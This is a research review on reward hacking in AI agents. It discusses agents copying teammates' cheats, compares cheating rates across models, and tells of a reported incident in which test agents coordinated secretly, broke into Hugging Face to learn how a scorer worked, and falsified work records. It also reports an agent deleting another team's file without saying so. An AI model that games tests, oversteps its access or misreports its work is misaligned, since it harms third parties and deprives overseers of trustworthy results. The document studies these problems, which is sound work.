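Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. An earlier post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending, but no slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

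The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Horizons are also much shorter when the work has to be reliable or is less tidy. In early 2026, the best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only an hour and a half at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and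 41 times Google's. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

This unevenness arises because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Models have therefore improved fastest in the areas where developers can apply the most optimization pressure, and in those same areas a flaw in the checker can shape the model.

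Long tasks give an agent more chances to find such a flaw. When METR reviewed runs that had apparently succeeded on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. This figure alone doesn't show that agents cheat more often on longer tasks, because cheating makes up a larger share of passes when honest passes are rarer. Suppose an agent cheats successfully on 5% of attempts at any task. Cheating would account for about 5% of its passes on easy tasks if it solves 90% of them honestly, but 20% of its passes on hard tasks if it solves only 20% of them honestly.

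### More agents at once

Companies can also widen a search by running more agents in parallel. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of cybersecurity tests. Running such agents separately is similar to drawing more samples from one model, but if they share what they find, a discovery by one can change what all of them do.

Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a certain exploit. There is a 63% chance that at least one will find it. If the agents are isolated, an average of one agent uses it. If every agent adopts whatever any agent finds, an average of about 6,300 use it.

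*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how readily agents copy each other in 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Teams shared a record of their members' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% did.

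An agent that sees a successful cheat learns both a method and that the method works. To separate the two, Vaid changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labeled "accepted", but most also copied it when it was labeled "rejected". This looks more like imitation than a careful search for the highest score, since an agent has little reason to expect a rejected solution to pass.

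The habit also carried over to new problems. When given a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The models' weights did not change during any of this. Agents in a group can therefore behave very differently from how they behave alone, even if training kept each of them close to its base model.

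### How often models cheat

METR's 2025 report on reward hacking showed that a leading model, o3, would cheat when it could, for example by taking an answer from its scoring program. The more recent *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, compares how often different models cheat when acting as agents in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The scenarios cover tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

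The table combines results from the tracker's front page and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which reports other results from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
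| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the strongest public models, and both are near the top of the table. Cheating rates differ greatly even within one company, from 8.0% to 62.8% among Google's models. Cheating does not simply rise with ability or the amount of training, because the strongest models should then be among the worst. What developers reward and how they respond to cheating during training must also matter.

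The ranking can't show how much each factor matters, because outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning each model received or what its rewards were. All of these models might cheat more if their developers trained them longer on the same flawed tasks. A low score could also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test, much as Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to slow down when his system measured them.

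Cheating rates also vary with the task. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026 and caught all five cheating, and that most did not admit it when asked.

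The amount of cheating found also depends on how carefully people look. Two earlier audits of cybersecurity tests found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) individually examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models. When the models weren't told not to cheat, 37.1% of their successful attempts involved cheating. They passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but solved 26.1% honestly. A company that trained on the pass rate alone would have rewarded honest and dishonest passes equally.

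### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI meant each to work alone. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

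The tasks partly explain the agents' behaviour. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a secret code. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. An agent given one of these targets could pass only by cheating, whatever its ability or intentions.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the codes without doing the tasks. But they believed a scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify any agent that had taken a shortcut, so they put most of their effort into trying to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and finding answers to their tasks was at most a secondary goal.

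The scorer OpenAI used didn't actually read these records, and an agent could have earned full marks just by submitting the code. The agents got their belief from the benchmark's published paper, and hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. Agents can therefore go to extremes to earn a score that they only imagine. Making the real scorer harder to exploit wouldn't have removed this motive.

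Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, to collect information for the others rather than maximize their own scores. Many of these agents believed they had already been disqualified, so they had little to lose. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might be part of the explanation.

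If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% of them took part in the break-in. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack joined it. A safety test that ran a few agents in true isolation could have missed the problem.

The incident also bears on the argument that developers will notice harmful behaviour and stop it early. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. In early July, their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI paused some of its evaluations, investigated and erased the messages. Agents were communicating again within about a day of the restart. OpenAI had fixed part of the problem, but the agents still tended to look for other agents and cooperate with them.

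We can't yet conclude from the incident that more reinforcement learning caused this behaviour, because the investigators didn't study how training had produced it. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for investigations into whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened such behaviour. The investigators also didn't study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agents were apparently trying to pass a test rather than seeking power for its own sake. The setting was also unusual, because OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software and had switched off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for the test. Attacking an unauthorized target was therefore a smaller departure from their task than it would be for an agent writing a spreadsheet.

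The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 long records, even though it was one of the models involved. They caught several of its errors but can't rule out others. Cotra, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot.

### Limits on the pressure

The most obvious limits on optimization are time and money. Training on long tasks is slow because the model has to finish an attempt before anyone can score it. If each attempt took an hour and the updates ran one after another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 8,000 training steps would take 333 days. Developers can overlap attempts and updates, but they still have to pay to generate all the text. A pass-or-fail score also provides at most one bit of information, even for an attempt of 100,000 tokens, whereas pre-training provides a target for every token.

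Developers may still pay for more reinforcement learning because, as Epoch AI points out, it can let models solve tasks that no amount of search would have solved. The price of reaching a given level of ability also falls quickly, so cost delays optimization pressure more than it limits it.

Better tests reduce the reward for cheating. In the Hugging Face case, a first step would be to remove the impossible tasks or give agents credit for reporting that a task is impossible, so that they have an honest way to succeed. For long tasks, METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people check the flagged runs before it publishes a time horizon. Developers could review training attempts the same way, though people can read only a tiny share of the millions in a large run.

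Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with the instructions than without them. The models also changed how they cheated, searching the web less and probing the test's own systems more.

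Training against cheating could affect behaviour more deeply than instructions do, because it changes the model itself. The low cheating rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggest that developers can reduce cheating substantially, though the published results don't show which methods worked. But penalties favour the kinds of cheating that monitors miss, as happened with Ofria's programs.

Monitoring has to be fast as well as accurate. Vaid found that 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, so a monitor that leaves rejected work where other agents can see it may help spread the method. Monitoring also needs records that the agents can't alter. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. These falsifications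 were obvious tests, and the investigators might have missed subtler changes.
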